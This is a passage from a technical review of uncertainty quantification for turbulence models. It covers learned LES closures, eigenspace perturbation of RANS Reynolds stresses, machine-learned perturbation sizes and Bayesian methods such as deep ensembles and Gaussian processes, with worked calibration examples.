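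Agdestein and Sanderse measured the first part without a neural network. They sorted the data into bins with similar gradient invariants and fitted the seven tensor-basis coefficients separately in each bin. The error was 44.2% with one bin for all the data and 43.9% with up to 65,536 bins. The tensor-basis network's 44.1% was therefore almost the best possible, and seven constants would have done nearly as well. Symmetry did not improve accuracy there because the one-point relation is so simple that even an ordinary network can learn it. A neighborhood contains more information, so it can lower the minimum error, which is consistent with the higher correlations in the channel.

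Averaging also explains the missing backscatter. Suppose that 70% of the small-scale states consistent with a given gradient transfer $+3$ units of energy and 30% transfer $-2$. The ideal closure transfers $+1.5$ every time, which is the correct average but includes no backscatter. In the table above, the learned closures produced backscatter at about 10% of points instead of 22%.

The same effect makes it harder to interpret the median energy transfer, which Agdestein and Sanderse read as a sign of excess damping. In a skewed distribution, the median can lie well below the mean, and averaging brings the two closer together. A closure with the right mean transfer can therefore have too high a median. In the forced LES runs, the total transfer was slightly below the reference.

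### Stochastic and generative closures

A stochastic closure adds a random term to represent the scatter that the average leaves out. Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026), in *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*, tested whether such a term gives the right growth of uncertainty. They used a shell model, a simplified system with one complex velocity for each range of eddy sizes, which imitates the transfer of energy between scales but has no geometry. This simplicity let them run 1,024 simulations from each of 256 starting states, which would take far too much computation for three-dimensional turbulence.

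In the fully resolved model, a tiny disturbance at the smallest scales reached the largest within about one turnover of the large eddies. Freitas and colleagues replaced the small scales with a network plus random noise, and the spread between simulations grew almost as it did in the resolved model, with a modest delay. When they switched the noise off after the first step, the spread grew much too late, especially near the cutoff. An ensemble of deterministic LES runs can therefore underestimate uncertainty over short times, even if its average statistics are good.

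This is an a posteriori result, but it covers only the shell model and the kind of flow used in training. The deterministic version was also made by removing the noise from the stochastic closure, without retraining. A second test with a simpler stochastic closure supported the conclusion. Freitas and colleagues set the size of the noise by a scaling rule with an adjustable constant, so the method does not yet learn how uncertain the closure should be.

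Random terms also affect the energy balance. A random kick $d$ changes the energy $v^2/2$ by $vd+d^2/2$. If the kick is independent of $v$, the first term averages to zero, but the second adds energy on average. The deterministic part of the closure then has to remove this added energy.

Generative closures learn the distribution of stresses for a given resolved field. *Generative AI for subgrid turbulence in large-eddy simulations* (Cheng and Liu, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which produces a sample of the stress by removing noise in steps from a random starting field. The model reconstructs stresses from coarse-grained DNS of the atmospheric boundary layer. This is an a priori task, so it does not test stability or transfer to other flows.

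Such a closure would also need to vary realistically in time. If it drew an independent error of size $s$ at every time step $\delta t$, the accumulated effect on the velocity after a time $T$ would be proportional to $s\sqrt{T\,\delta t}$, compared with $sT$ for an error that persists. With $T=1$ and $\delta t=0.001$, the effect of the independent errors would be about 3% as large. Halving the time step would reduce it further, even though the physical uncertainty had not changed.

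### Ensembles and perturbed stresses

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several trained closures. For one-point LES closures, this can greatly underestimate the scatter. If the best possible error is 43.9% and a network reaches 44.1%, the formula for the two parts of the error implies that the network is within roughly 5% of the ideal average. Several such networks would agree closely, so their disagreement would reflect almost none of the 44% that none of them can predict.

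Networks trained from different random starts can agree on a new flow and still be inaccurate. On the Taylor–Green vortex, the tensor-basis networks from five random starts gave a median energy transfer of 1.99 times the reference, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The other two designs without the Reynolds-number input gave 2.01 and 2.07. All of them had learned the calibration of forced turbulence. Ensembles can be more informative when their members run in the solver. Wu and Lele found that a small change to the network reduced the spectrum error there from 18.87 to 5.56.

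One can also perturb the subgrid stress directly, changing its size, eigenvalues or orientation relative to the strain, and run an LES for each change. Orientation is especially important because it controls the energy transfer. Realizability bounds are harder to apply than in RANS because many learned closures leave out the isotropic part of the stress, which acts like a pressure, and so do not supply the subgrid energy that sets the bounds. With a sharp cutoff filter, the bounds need not hold. Xiao and Cinnella's review of uncertainty methods covers LES only briefly, and none of the learned LES closures above was tested with perturbed stresses.

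### Judging intervals on flow statistics

Turbulence is chaotic, so two simulations that start almost identically eventually have their eddies in different places. A difference $\delta_0$ that grows as $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$ reaches size $\delta$ after a time $\ln(\delta/\delta_0)/\lambda$. Making the initial difference ten times smaller delays this by only $2.3/\lambda$, so even an excellent closure will not match the DNS eddy by eddy for long.

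Trajectory error can also reward the wrong closure. Let $u$ and $v$ be the velocity fluctuations in the DNS and the LES, with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Once they are uncorrelated,

$$\mathbb E|u-v|^2=\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2,$$

so the relative error is $\sqrt2$, or 141%. A closure that damps out all the fluctuations has $v=0$ and an error of only 100%. Agdestein and Sanderse therefore also compare energy spectra and energy transfer, which remain meaningful after the trajectories separate.

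For most engineering uses, an interval should cover a statistic such as mean drag, average wall heat flux or the mean reattachment point. It should also include the sampling error from the finite length of the simulation. If a quantity has standard deviation $\sigma$ and stays correlated for a time $T_c$, its average over a much longer time $T$ has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{2T_c/T}$, which is $0.1\sigma$ when $T=200T_c$. A longer run reduces this error but not the closure error, so the two should be estimated separately.

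Short forecasts, such as the path of a gust over the next few minutes, depend on the current state of the flow. For these forecasts, researchers can compare the spread of an ensemble with its actual error over many starting states, for as long as the forecast still has some skill.

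## Bounding the error by perturbing the stress

Eigenspace perturbation estimates the possible error in a RANS computation when there is no DNS to check it against, as is usual for a new flow. It replaces the modeled Reynolds stress with several extreme but physically possible ones, reruns the solver with each and takes the range of the results as the error estimate. Emory, Larsson and Iaccarino introduced changes in the shape of the stress in 2013, and Iaccarino, Mishra and Ghili added changes in its orientation in 2017. Several commercial and open-source flow solvers now offer the method, and researchers have used it to add error bounds to aerodynamic databases for aircraft.

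### Size, shape and orientation

The method starts by splitting the stress into three parts:

$$\tau=2k\left(v\Lambda v^{\mathsf T}+\tfrac13 I\right).$$

The turbulent kinetic energy $k$ sets the size of the stress. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\lambda_3$ of the anisotropy tensor, which form the diagonal of $\Lambda$, set its shape. The principal axes, which are the columns of $v$, set its orientation.

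To change the shape, the method moves the stress's position $x$ in the barycentric triangle a fraction $\Delta_B$ of the way toward a corner $x_t$. The position depends linearly on the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues move by the same fraction:

$$x^*=x+\Delta_B(x_t-x),\qquad \lambda^*=(1-\Delta_B)\lambda+\Delta_B\lambda_t,\qquad 0\le\Delta_B\le1.$$

If the original stress is realizable, so is the new one. With $\Delta_B=1$, the stress has the same limiting shape everywhere in the flow.

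Realizability places no limits on the orientation, so the method uses the limits on turbulence production instead. Let $\phi_1\ge\phi_2\ge\phi_3$ be the eigenvalues of $\tau$ and $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\sigma_3$ those of the mean strain rate. Whatever the orientation, the production $P_k=-\tau_{ij}S_{ij}$ satisfies

$$-(\phi_1\sigma_1+\phi_2\sigma_2+\phi_3\sigma_3)\;\le\;P_k\;\le\;-(\phi_1\sigma_3+\phi_2\sigma_2+\phi_3\sigma_1).$$

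In a linear eddy-viscosity model, the stress and the strain rate have the same principal axes, and the fluctuations are strongest in the direction in which the mean flow compresses the fluid most. This alignment already gives the maximum production. Swapping the first and third axes of the stress gives the minimum.

Most users do not perturb $k$ directly, because it has no upper limit. However, $k$ still changes during the run because its transport equation contains the perturbed production term.

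The usual set has five runs at $\Delta_B=1$: the one-component shape with maximum and minimum production, the two-component shape with maximum and minimum production, and the isotropic shape, which has no orientation to change. If $\Delta_B<1$, the last shape is not quite isotropic and also needs two runs, which makes six. For a result $q$ such as drag, the width of the envelope is

$$\Delta q=\max(q_0,\dots,q_5)-\min(q_0,\dots,q_5),$$

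where $q_0$ comes from the unperturbed model.

### One point with numbers

The logarithmic layer again serves as an example. There the SST model gives $b_{12}=-0.15$, eigenvalues of 0.15, 0 and −0.15, and a production equal to the dissipation $\varepsilon$. The axes for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_3$ lie at 45° to the wall, so $b_{12}=(\lambda_3-\lambda_1)/2$, and swapping these axes reverses the sign of $b_{12}$. Every row of the table uses the same velocity gradient, $k$ and $\varepsilon$.

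| Stress | Eigenvalues | $b_{12}$ | $P_k/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.15, 0, −0.15 | −0.15 | 1.0 |
| One-component, maximum production | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −0.50 | 3.3 |
| One-component, minimum production | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | +0.50 | −3.3 |
| Two-component, maximum production | 1/6, 1/6, −1/3 | −0.25 | 1.7 |
| Two-component, minimum production | 1/6, 1/6, −1/3 | +0.25 | −1.7 |
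| Isotropic | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Modelers calibrated SST on this layer, and its value of −0.15 is close to the truth. The perturbed values still range from −0.5 to +0.5, because the method has no information about where the model is accurate.

### What the envelope means

The envelope is the range of solver predictions for a few possible stresses. It has no associated probability, so it is not a 95% interval, and its middle is not necessarily the most likely value.

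The envelope's width depends heavily on $\Delta_B$, and no physical principle determines which value below 1 to use. Matha and Kucharczyk (2022), in *Applicability of machine learning in uncertainty quantification of turbulence models*, measured this dependence in a converging–diverging channel. At one station, the area of the velocity band was 0.19 for $\Delta_B=0.1$, 0.53 for 0.5 and 0.91 for 1. Heyse and Iaccarino (2022), in *Data-Driven and Physics-Constrained Uncertainty Quantification for Turbulence Models*, changed only the shape and compared the envelopes with experiments. For a backward-facing step, the envelope at $\Delta_B=0.05$ was so thin it was barely visible. At $\Delta_B=1$ it covered much of the data but extended far beyond them in most places. In a widening channel, the full perturbation also produced a separated region near the top wall, where the real flow does not separate.

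The range of predictions from a full perturbation can also fail to contain the true value, because the flow equations are nonlinear and the most extreme stress need not produce the most extreme velocity or drag. Matha and Kucharczyk simulated the channel flow with 61 target shapes spread over the whole triangle. The one-component corner bounded the velocity profiles on one side almost everywhere, but some interior points gave more extreme profiles than the isotropic corner. Some of these runs had not converged, which weakens the result.

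In *Turbulence model uncertainty estimation via Monte Carlo perturbation*, Gori (2025) ran a larger test, drawing target shapes uniformly at random from the whole triangle and keeping the original axes. The test used 10,000 runs for a backward-facing step and 1,000 for each angle of attack of a NACA 0012 airfoil. Gori compared the samples with an envelope from the unperturbed model and three perturbed runs, one for each corner, omitting the two minimum-production runs of the usual set. For the step, this envelope contained most of the samples. For the airfoil at 6°, it was too narrow, and many samples fell outside it for lift, drag, their ratio and the pitching moment. At 18°, near stall, it was too wide, because the corners gave results that were very unlikely among the samples.

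The random samples are drawn with equal probability over the triangle because the true stress is unknown, and Gori notes that many of the sampled states are possible but implausible. Each run also applies one target shape to the whole flow, although a real model's error varies from place to place. On the step, most of the measured pressures lay outside both the envelope from the corner runs and the band of two standard deviations from the samples. Errors in $k$, in the model's other transport equation or from the coarse grid could all contribute to this mismatch, and changing the shape of the stress does not represent them.

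Matha, Kucharczyk and Morsbach (2022), in *Evaluation of physics constrained data-driven methods for turbulence model uncertainty quantification*, argue that the method shows how sensitive a result is to the limiting states of turbulence, and that it should not be judged by whether its range covers measurements. They say nobody should expect the range to include errors from boundary conditions, manufacturing tolerances or a two-dimensional model of a three-dimensional experiment. This is a fair description of the method, but it means an engineer cannot treat the top of the range as a safe design value for drag, because the true drag may be higher.

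### Consistency and arbitrary choices

The minimum-production runs have drawn the most criticism. In the table above, swapping the axes reverses the sign of $b_{12}$ and of the production, which is equivalent to a negative eddy viscosity. Negative production does occur in small regions of some real flows, but not throughout an ordinary boundary layer. Matha and Morsbach (2023), in *Physically constrained eigenspace perturbation for turbulence model uncertainty estimation*, therefore replace the swap with a rotation by an angle $\alpha$ about the second axis. In simple shear this gives

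$$b_{12}^*=\tfrac12(\lambda_3-\lambda_1)\cos2\alpha.$$

The swap corresponds to a rotation of 90°. The shear stress reaches zero at 45° and then changes sign, so they propose 45° as the limit. A 45° rotation also gives zero production in any plane incompressible flow computed with a linear model. In simple shear, a rotation limited to 45° does not widen the range of shear stress, because the isotropic run already gives zero shear stress.

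Solvers often cannot converge even with permitted stresses, especially when the perturbation reduces turbulence production. The common workaround blends the perturbed stress with the original one, using a moderation factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tau_f=\tau+f(\tau^*-\tau).$$

If only the shape changes, blending the stresses is the same as multiplying $\Delta_B$ by $f$. This no longer holds when the axes are swapped, as Matha and Morsbach (2023) point out in *Improved self-consistency of the Reynolds stress tensor eigenspace perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification*. In the example, if the target is the one-component shape with swapped axes and $f=0.1$, moving a tenth of the way toward that corner should reduce the isotropic weight $C_3$ from 0.55 to 0.50. Blending the stresses instead raises it to 0.80, because their shear components have opposite signs and partly cancel. The run is then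 labeled one-component but tests a nearly isotropic stress. Choosing $\Delta_B$ and the rotation angle separately avoids this.

Solver convergence still limits the size of the perturbation. For the converging–diverging channel, Matha and Morsbach could use the full shape change toward the one- and two-component corners, but only $\Delta_B=0.2$ toward the isotropic corner. The largest rotations at which the solver converged were between 9° and 22.5°. The runs toward the one- and two-component corners removed the separated region on the lower wall, while those toward the isotropic corner made it too long. Most of the DNS values lay within the very wide range spanned by these runs.

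For a NACA 4412 airfoil near stall, Matha and colleagues used the highest moderation factor that kept fluctuations in the force on the airfoil below 2%. The factor was 1 for the two maximum-production runs, but only 0.03 and 0.05 for the minimum-production runs and 0.1 for the isotropic one. The envelope therefore includes the full perturbation toward more turbulence but only a few percent of the perturbation toward less. This may matter because standard models tend to predict too little separation on airfoils near stall, and weaker turbulence would produce more of it. Matha and colleagues call the need for an arbitrary factor unsatisfactory but know of no other remedy.

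The same issue affects Gori's comparison, which left out the swapped axes for the reasons above but kept the default factor of 0.1 in SU2, an open-source flow solver. If this factor works as in the formula for $\tau_f$, each run moved the stress only a tenth of the way to its sampled target, so the samples covered only a small region around the original model rather than the whole triangle.

Sampling can take much less computation than 1,000 random runs. Gori fitted a polynomial to 64 runs of the NACA 0012 airfoil, and it closely reproduced the results of the 1,000 random samples at every angle. However, 64 runs is still far more than five, and adding changes in orientation or variation in space would require more.

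### Learning how far to move the stress

In 2021 Heyse, Mishra and Iaccarino proposed learning a different perturbation size for each point of the flow. The target is the distance in the triangle between the RANS and the DNS stress,

$$p=\lVert x_{\mathrm{DNS}}-x_{\mathrm{RANS}}\rVert,$$

with each side of the triangle equal to 1. A random forest learns to predict $p$ from local RANS quantities. In a new flow, the method moves each point by the predicted distance toward each corner in turn, or to the corner itself if that is closer.

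For the point in the logarithmic layer, a predicted distance of 0.2 corresponds to $\Delta_B=0.27$ toward the one-component corner, 0.31 toward the two-component corner and 0.50 toward the isotropic corner. With the original axes, $b_{12}$ then ranges from −0.24 to −0.07, compared with −0.5 to 0 for the full perturbation. However, $p$ is only a distance, so even if the forest predicts it perfectly, the true stress may lie in a direction that none of the three runs tests.

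Heyse and Iaccarino trained a forest with 12 inputs on DNS of the flow over a wavy wall at a Reynolds number of 6,850. They tested it on the backward-facing step at 36,000 and the widening channel at 20,000, and report that its envelopes represented the true error better than those from a uniform perturbation. This was a fairly mild test of transfer, since all three flows separate where the passage widens. They also tried to learn the rotation of the axes but failed, because an axis has no natural positive direction and its components can therefore flip sign between neighboring points.

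Matha and colleagues trained their forest, which predicts the error of the SST model from 56 inputs, on plane channels, periodic hills, a wavy wall and the converging–diverging channel. They then applied it to the NACA 4412 airfoil at a Reynolds number of 1.52 million. The envelopes for pressure and friction were narrower than with uniform perturbations, and every perturbed run predicted a separated region, whereas the full one- and two-component perturbations with maximum production had removed it. Neither the uniform nor the learned envelope contained all the measured pressures. Comparing the widths requires some caution, because the weaker perturbations also allowed higher moderation factors, such as 0.2 instead of 0.03 for the one-component run with minimum production.

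Two other studies use more of the information in the data. *Extending turbulence model uncertainty quantification using machine learning* (2022) uses a forest to predict both coordinates of the shift toward the reference stress, which gives a correction as well as a distance. *Deep Learning to advance the Eigenspace Perturbation Method* (2022) replaces the forest with a neural network, on the grounds that such networks can approximate any function.

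Chu and Qian (2025), in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Turbulence Models*, also use a neural network, but theirs changes the size of the stress. It is a small convolutional network with 86 parameters, which reads the values of $k$ from RANS at neighboring points and predicts the DNS value. The corrected stress is

$$\tau^{\mathrm{corr}}=2\hat k\left(b^{\mathrm{RANS}}+\tfrac13I\right),$$

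where $\hat k$ is the network's prediction. The data come from an SD7003 airfoil at 8° and a Reynolds number of 60,000, and from periodic hills at 5,600. For the hills, Chu and Qian trained on $\alpha=1.0$ and tested on slopes from 0.8 to 1.2. The error in $k$ fell by one to two orders of magnitude, which is a large gain on closely related flows.

They describe the result as tighter and better calibrated uncertainty estimates, but the evidence they give is the error in $k$. They report no envelope widths or coverage, so their calibration claim remains untested. Correcting $k$ gives one new prediction, and getting a range requires perturbing further around it. Matha and colleagues had decided not to learn $k$ or the axes for this reason, saying that it would produce a corrected turbulence model instead of an uncertainty estimate.

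### The generalization problem returns

Like a learned closure, a learned perturbation size comes from a regression on local flow quantities trained on a few flows, so it can fail for the same reasons. Matha and colleagues tested their forest on each type of flow, with and without that type in the training data. The errors below are root mean square errors in $p$.

| Test flow | Included in training | Left out of training |
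|---|---|---|
| Converging–diverging channel | 0.010 | 0.098 |
| Wavy wall | 0.029 | 0.133 |
| Periodic hills | 0.028 | 0.095 |
| Plane channel | 0.014 | 0.051 |

Leaving out the flow made the error about three to ten times as large. An error of 0.1 is modest on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is half the distance in the example above. The average also doesn't show whether the forest predicted too much or too little uncertainty.

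A change in Reynolds number alone can make the prediction less accurate. Matha and Kucharczyk trained a forest on plane channels at $Re_\tau=180$, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,200, then tested it at 550. The error was 0.030, compared with 0.012 on the training data, and over most of the channel the prediction resembled the true values for $Re_\tau=1{,}000$. The inputs change steadily with Reynolds number, but $p$ does not, so the forest interpolated between the wrong values. This happened even though they had chosen the forest's settings to give the best result on the test flow.

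In the converging–diverging channel, Matha and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between distance from the training data and the error in $p$, similar to the weak relation Mandler and Weigand found for their closure. Chu (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, argues more broadly that many learned models of turbulence error overfit and are accurate only for the flows they were trained on.

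The most dangerous mistake is to predict a small $p$ in an unfamiliar flow where the turbulence model is badly wrong. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can never predict an error larger than the largest in that data. If a forest trained only on channels and hills is applied to an impinging jet, it may match the impact point to a region of a channel where the turbulence model's error is small, and the envelope at the impact point will then be too narrow. A uniform perturbation at $\Delta_B=1$ often gives an envelope that is much too wide, but the size of the perturbation does not depend on how closely the inputs resemble the training data.

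These studies all perturb standard eddy-viscosity models, and the method would need two changes to work with a learned closure. If the closure has nonlinear terms, its stress no longer has the same principal axes as the strain rate, so the maximum-production runs would have to realign them. The values of $p$ would also have to come from flows that the closure was not trained on. Otherwise the forest would learn the closure's small errors on its training flows and predict envelopes that are too narrow on new ones.

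## Closures that report their own uncertainty

Some learned closures, unlike eigenspace perturbation, predict a probability distribution for the stress, such as $b_{12}=-0.15$ with a standard deviation of 0.03. Researchers can test this distribution against data. If the stated standard deviation is much smaller than the actual error, the estimate is overconfident and leads engineers to accept bad predictions. If it is much larger, the estimate is underconfident and leads them to discard good ones.

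### Averaging over many possible closures

Many sets of network weights fit the same training data about equally well but predict different stresses at a new input. Bayesian methods keep all of them and give each set of weights $w$ a probability that depends on how well it fits the training data $\mathcal D$:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal D\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

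The prior $p(w)$ is the probability before any data arrive, and usually favors small weights. The posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$ is the probability afterwards. The posterior predictive integral averages the predictions for inputs $q$ over all possible weights:

$$p(b\mid q,\mathcal D)=\int p(b\mid q,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(b\mid q,w_m),\qquad w_m\sim p(w\mid\mathcal D).$$

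Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly for a network with hundreds of weights, so the sum on the right approximates it using $M$ sets of weights drawn from the posterior. Drawing them is also hard, because the denominator in the first formula is another integral over all possible weights. Methods for neural networks differ mainly in how they handle this difficulty.

### How each method trains and predicts

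A deep ensemble consists of $M$ copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. At prediction time all the copies run, and their mean and spread give the prediction and its uncertainty. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, explain the connection to Bayes' rule. Ordinary training minimises

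$$\sum_n\lVert b_n-f_w(q_n)\rVert^2+c\,\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $f_w$ is the network and $c$ sets the penalty on large weights. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, this is the negative logarithm of the posterior for Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Each copy therefore ends near a peak of the posterior, and different starts can reach different peaks. The ensemble ignores how wide each peak is. Its training time and memory grow in proportion to $M$, although the copies can train in parallel.

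Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, each pass sets a few randomly chosen nodes to zero. The method keeps doing this at prediction time, when most users switch it off. Repeated passes with the same input then give different outputs, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. The sampled networks share most of their weights, so they tend to be similar functions. The user has to choose the dropout rate, which directly affects the spread.

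A variational Bayesian network replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $r_\psi(w)$, usually a Gaussian with an adjustable mean and standard deviation for each weight. Training adjusts these parameters $\psi$ to maximise the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathcal L(\psi)=\mathbb E_{r_\psi}\!\left[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\!\left(r_\psi(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\right).$$

The first term rewards a good fit. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and it penalises moving away from the prior. The bound works because

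$$\log p(\mathcal D)=\mathcal L(\psi)+\mathrm{KL}\!\left(r_\psi(w)\,\Vert\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\right).$$

The left side does not depend on $\psi$, so raising $\mathcal L$ brings $r_\psi$ closer to the posterior without computing $p(\mathcal D)$. To predict, one draws weights from $r_\psi$ and runs the network once per draw. The usual choice of $r_\psi$ treats the weights as independent and covers only one peak of the posterior, which can make the spread of the predictions too small. Eidi and colleagues first fitted the means alone and then phased in the second term, because otherwise their network did not resolve sharp changes in the stress.

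A Gaussian process uses no network. It treats the target values at all points, old and new, as jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that falls as their inputs move apart. A common choice for the covariance is

$$k(q,q')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-q'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Let $K$ hold the covariances between all pairs of training points, $k_*$ those between the training points and the new point, and $y$ the training targets, with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. The prediction at the new point has

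$$\text{mean}=k_*^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=s^2-k_*^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

Training fits only $s$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_n$. Once they are fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the targets, so the standard deviation in effect measures how well the training set covers the query point. With a single noise-free training point at distance $d$ from the query point, the variance is $s^2(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2})$, which is 1% of its maximum at $d=0.1\ell$ and 63% at $d=\ell$.

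A mean-variance network has an extra output for the standard deviation $\sigma(q)$ alongside the predicted mean $\mu(q)$. For each training value, it minimises

$$\ln\sigma(q)+\frac{(b-\mu(q))^2}{2\sigma(q)^2}.$$

The second term penalises errors that are large compared with $\sigma$, and the first discourages the network from making $\sigma$ very large. For fixed inputs, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error. The network produces both outputs in a single pass, so prediction takes little compute, but one set of weights gives no information about what other weights would have predicted.

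Sparse Bayesian methods apply the same reasoning to short formulas. Eidi and colleagues describe a 2022 closure by Cherroud and colleagues, who start from a fixed library of tensor terms and put a prior on each coefficient that favors zero. Terms that the data do not support drop out, and the rest keep a distribution of possible coefficients. Since the formula is linear in its coefficients, their posterior is Gaussian once the noise level and the width of each prior are set. An engineer can read the resulting formula and run the solver with different coefficient values. However, the uncertainty covers only the coefficients of terms in the library, not the possibility that the library lacks the right term.

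### Splitting the variance

Suppose that each sampled network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. The total variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}[b]=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

For example, three networks predict $b_{12}$ as −0.14, −0.15 and −0.16, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. The aleatoric variance is 0.0016. The epistemic variance, which comes from the differences between the networks' predictions, is 0.000067, only 4% of the total. The total standard deviation is 0.041. An ensemble of networks with no variance output would give a standard deviation of 0.008.

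### Testing an uncertainty estimate

Suppose that a closure makes these five predictions of $b_{12}$. The numbers are invented.

| Point | Stated standard deviation | Actual error | Error ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.060 | 1.5 |

For a Gaussian prediction, the 50% interval extends 0.67 standard deviations on either side of the mean, the 68% interval 1 and the 95% interval 1.96. Their actual coverage here is 40% (A and C), 60% (A, C and D) and 80% (all but B). Calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage:

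$$\frac{0.10+0.08+0.15}{3}=0.11.$$

Grogan and colleagues also use the miscalibration area, which adds up the same gap over all levels from 0 to 100%.

Sharpness is the average stated standard deviation, 0.022 in this example. A smaller value is better only if coverage is also good. Good coverage is not enough by itself, because very wide intervals cover almost everything.

The negative log-likelihood combines accuracy and uncertainty in one score, and lower is better. For each point it is

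$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)+\ln\sigma+\tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{error}}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

and the average here is −1.81. Point B contributes +0.81, while every other point contributes less than −1. If the closure had stated 0.03 at B instead of 0.01, the average would improve to −2.39. A few very overconfident predictions can therefore dominate this score.

Sparsification tests whether the points with the largest stated uncertainty have the largest errors. The mean error of all five points is 0.026. Removing points one at a time in order of stated uncertainty (E, D, C) changes the mean to 0.017, then 0.015, then 0.018. Removing them in order of actual error (E, B, D) gives 0.017, 0.013 and 0.008. Plotting the means against the number of points removed gives two curves. The area between them is the sparsification error, which would be zero for a perfect ranking. The first curve rises at the end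 because point B, which has a small stated uncertainty but a large error, has not been removed.

A closure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Doubling every standard deviation changes the coverage but not the ranking. Giving every point the same well-chosen standard deviation can produce good coverage, but an engineer cannot use it to locate the errors.

### A test with a known answer

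Grogan and colleagues compared five methods on a problem where they could compute the true values at any point. Their reference was an explicit algebraic stress model of the kind Dehtyriov and colleagues build on. Its three coefficients, $G_1$ to $G_3$, depend only on the squared strain and rotation magnitudes. $G_1$ is a root of a cubic equation, and the formula for that root changes with the sign of the discriminant, which divides the inputs into two regimes.

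They trained on 80,000 points, validated on 40,000 and tested on a grid of 490,000. They spaced the inputs evenly on a logarithmic scale, because most of the variation in the coefficients occurs at small inputs. Taking logarithms also let them use networks with 963 weights instead of nearly 40,000. The ensemble had 40 members. The approximate Gaussian process summarised the data with 1,000 representative points.

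They trained every method first on both regimes and then on only one, but always tested on the whole grid. The scores below are the root mean square error in the coefficients and the negative log-likelihood per test point.

| Method | Error (×10⁻³), both regimes | Error, discriminant ≥ 0 only | Error, discriminant ≤ 0 only | Likelihood score, both regimes | Score, discriminant ≥ 0 only | Score, discriminant ≤ 0 only |
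|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.46 | 37.6 | 41.4 | −21.3 | −12.0 | −11.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.85 | 42.7 | 58.9 | −18.9 | 2,400 | 46,000 |
| Variational network | 0.88 | 28.1 | 82.3 | −17.2 | −5.6 | −4.0 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.02 | 17.7 | 27.6 | −21.9 | −7.3 | −9.1 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 1.68 | 20.5 | 59.0 | −12.5 | −8.4 | 18.0 |

With one regime missing, the ensemble's error rose 80 to 90 times, from 0.00046 to about 0.04. No method generalised well to the missing regime. The exact Gaussian process was the most accurate throughout, but for 80,000 points its covariance matrix has 6.4 billion entries, which take up about 51 GB in double precision. Doubling the data would multiply the memory by four and the computing time by eight. With both regimes available, the Gaussian process's intervals also appear to have been much too wide. Its miscalibration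 area was 0.40, the worst of the five methods. Its likelihood score would have been about −28 if its standard deviations had equalled its actual error.

The ensemble had the best likelihood score of the network methods in every test, and the best of all five methods when a regime was missing from the training data. When the models were trained only on points with negative discriminant, the largest errors were not at the points furthest from the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty tracked these errors better than that of the other methods, whose uncertainty mostly grew with distance. Mandler and Weigand also found that distance from the training data is a poor guide to error.

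The ensemble was still overconfident near the edge of the training data. Its miscalibration area barely reflected this, rising only from 0.10 to between 0.12 and 0.14 while the error grew more than eightyfold. Both the miscalibration area and the likelihood score look better because they average the missing regime with familiar points, where the ensemble was very accurate. Scoring the missing regime separately would be more informative.

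The ranking of the other networks is less certain. The variational network had a smaller error than the ensemble when one regime was missing, but twice the ensemble's error when the other was missing. Grogan and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the variational network's random start. They give the dropout rate as 0.1%. At that rate, over 90% of passes through such a small network would drop no nodes and give identical outputs. This could explain the dropout network's extreme overconfidence, and it makes the result weak evidence against dropout at more usual rates.

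The test also leaves out much of what makes turbulence closures difficult. The true outputs had no noise, and identical inputs always gave the same output, so there was no aleatoric uncertainty to estimate. Only two inputs mattered, so the 80,000 points were equivalent to a grid with 283 values along each axis. With five inputs, the same number of points would provide fewer than 10 values along each axis. The study also did not solve for a flow, so it does not show whether the intervals would cover the true velocity or heat flux.

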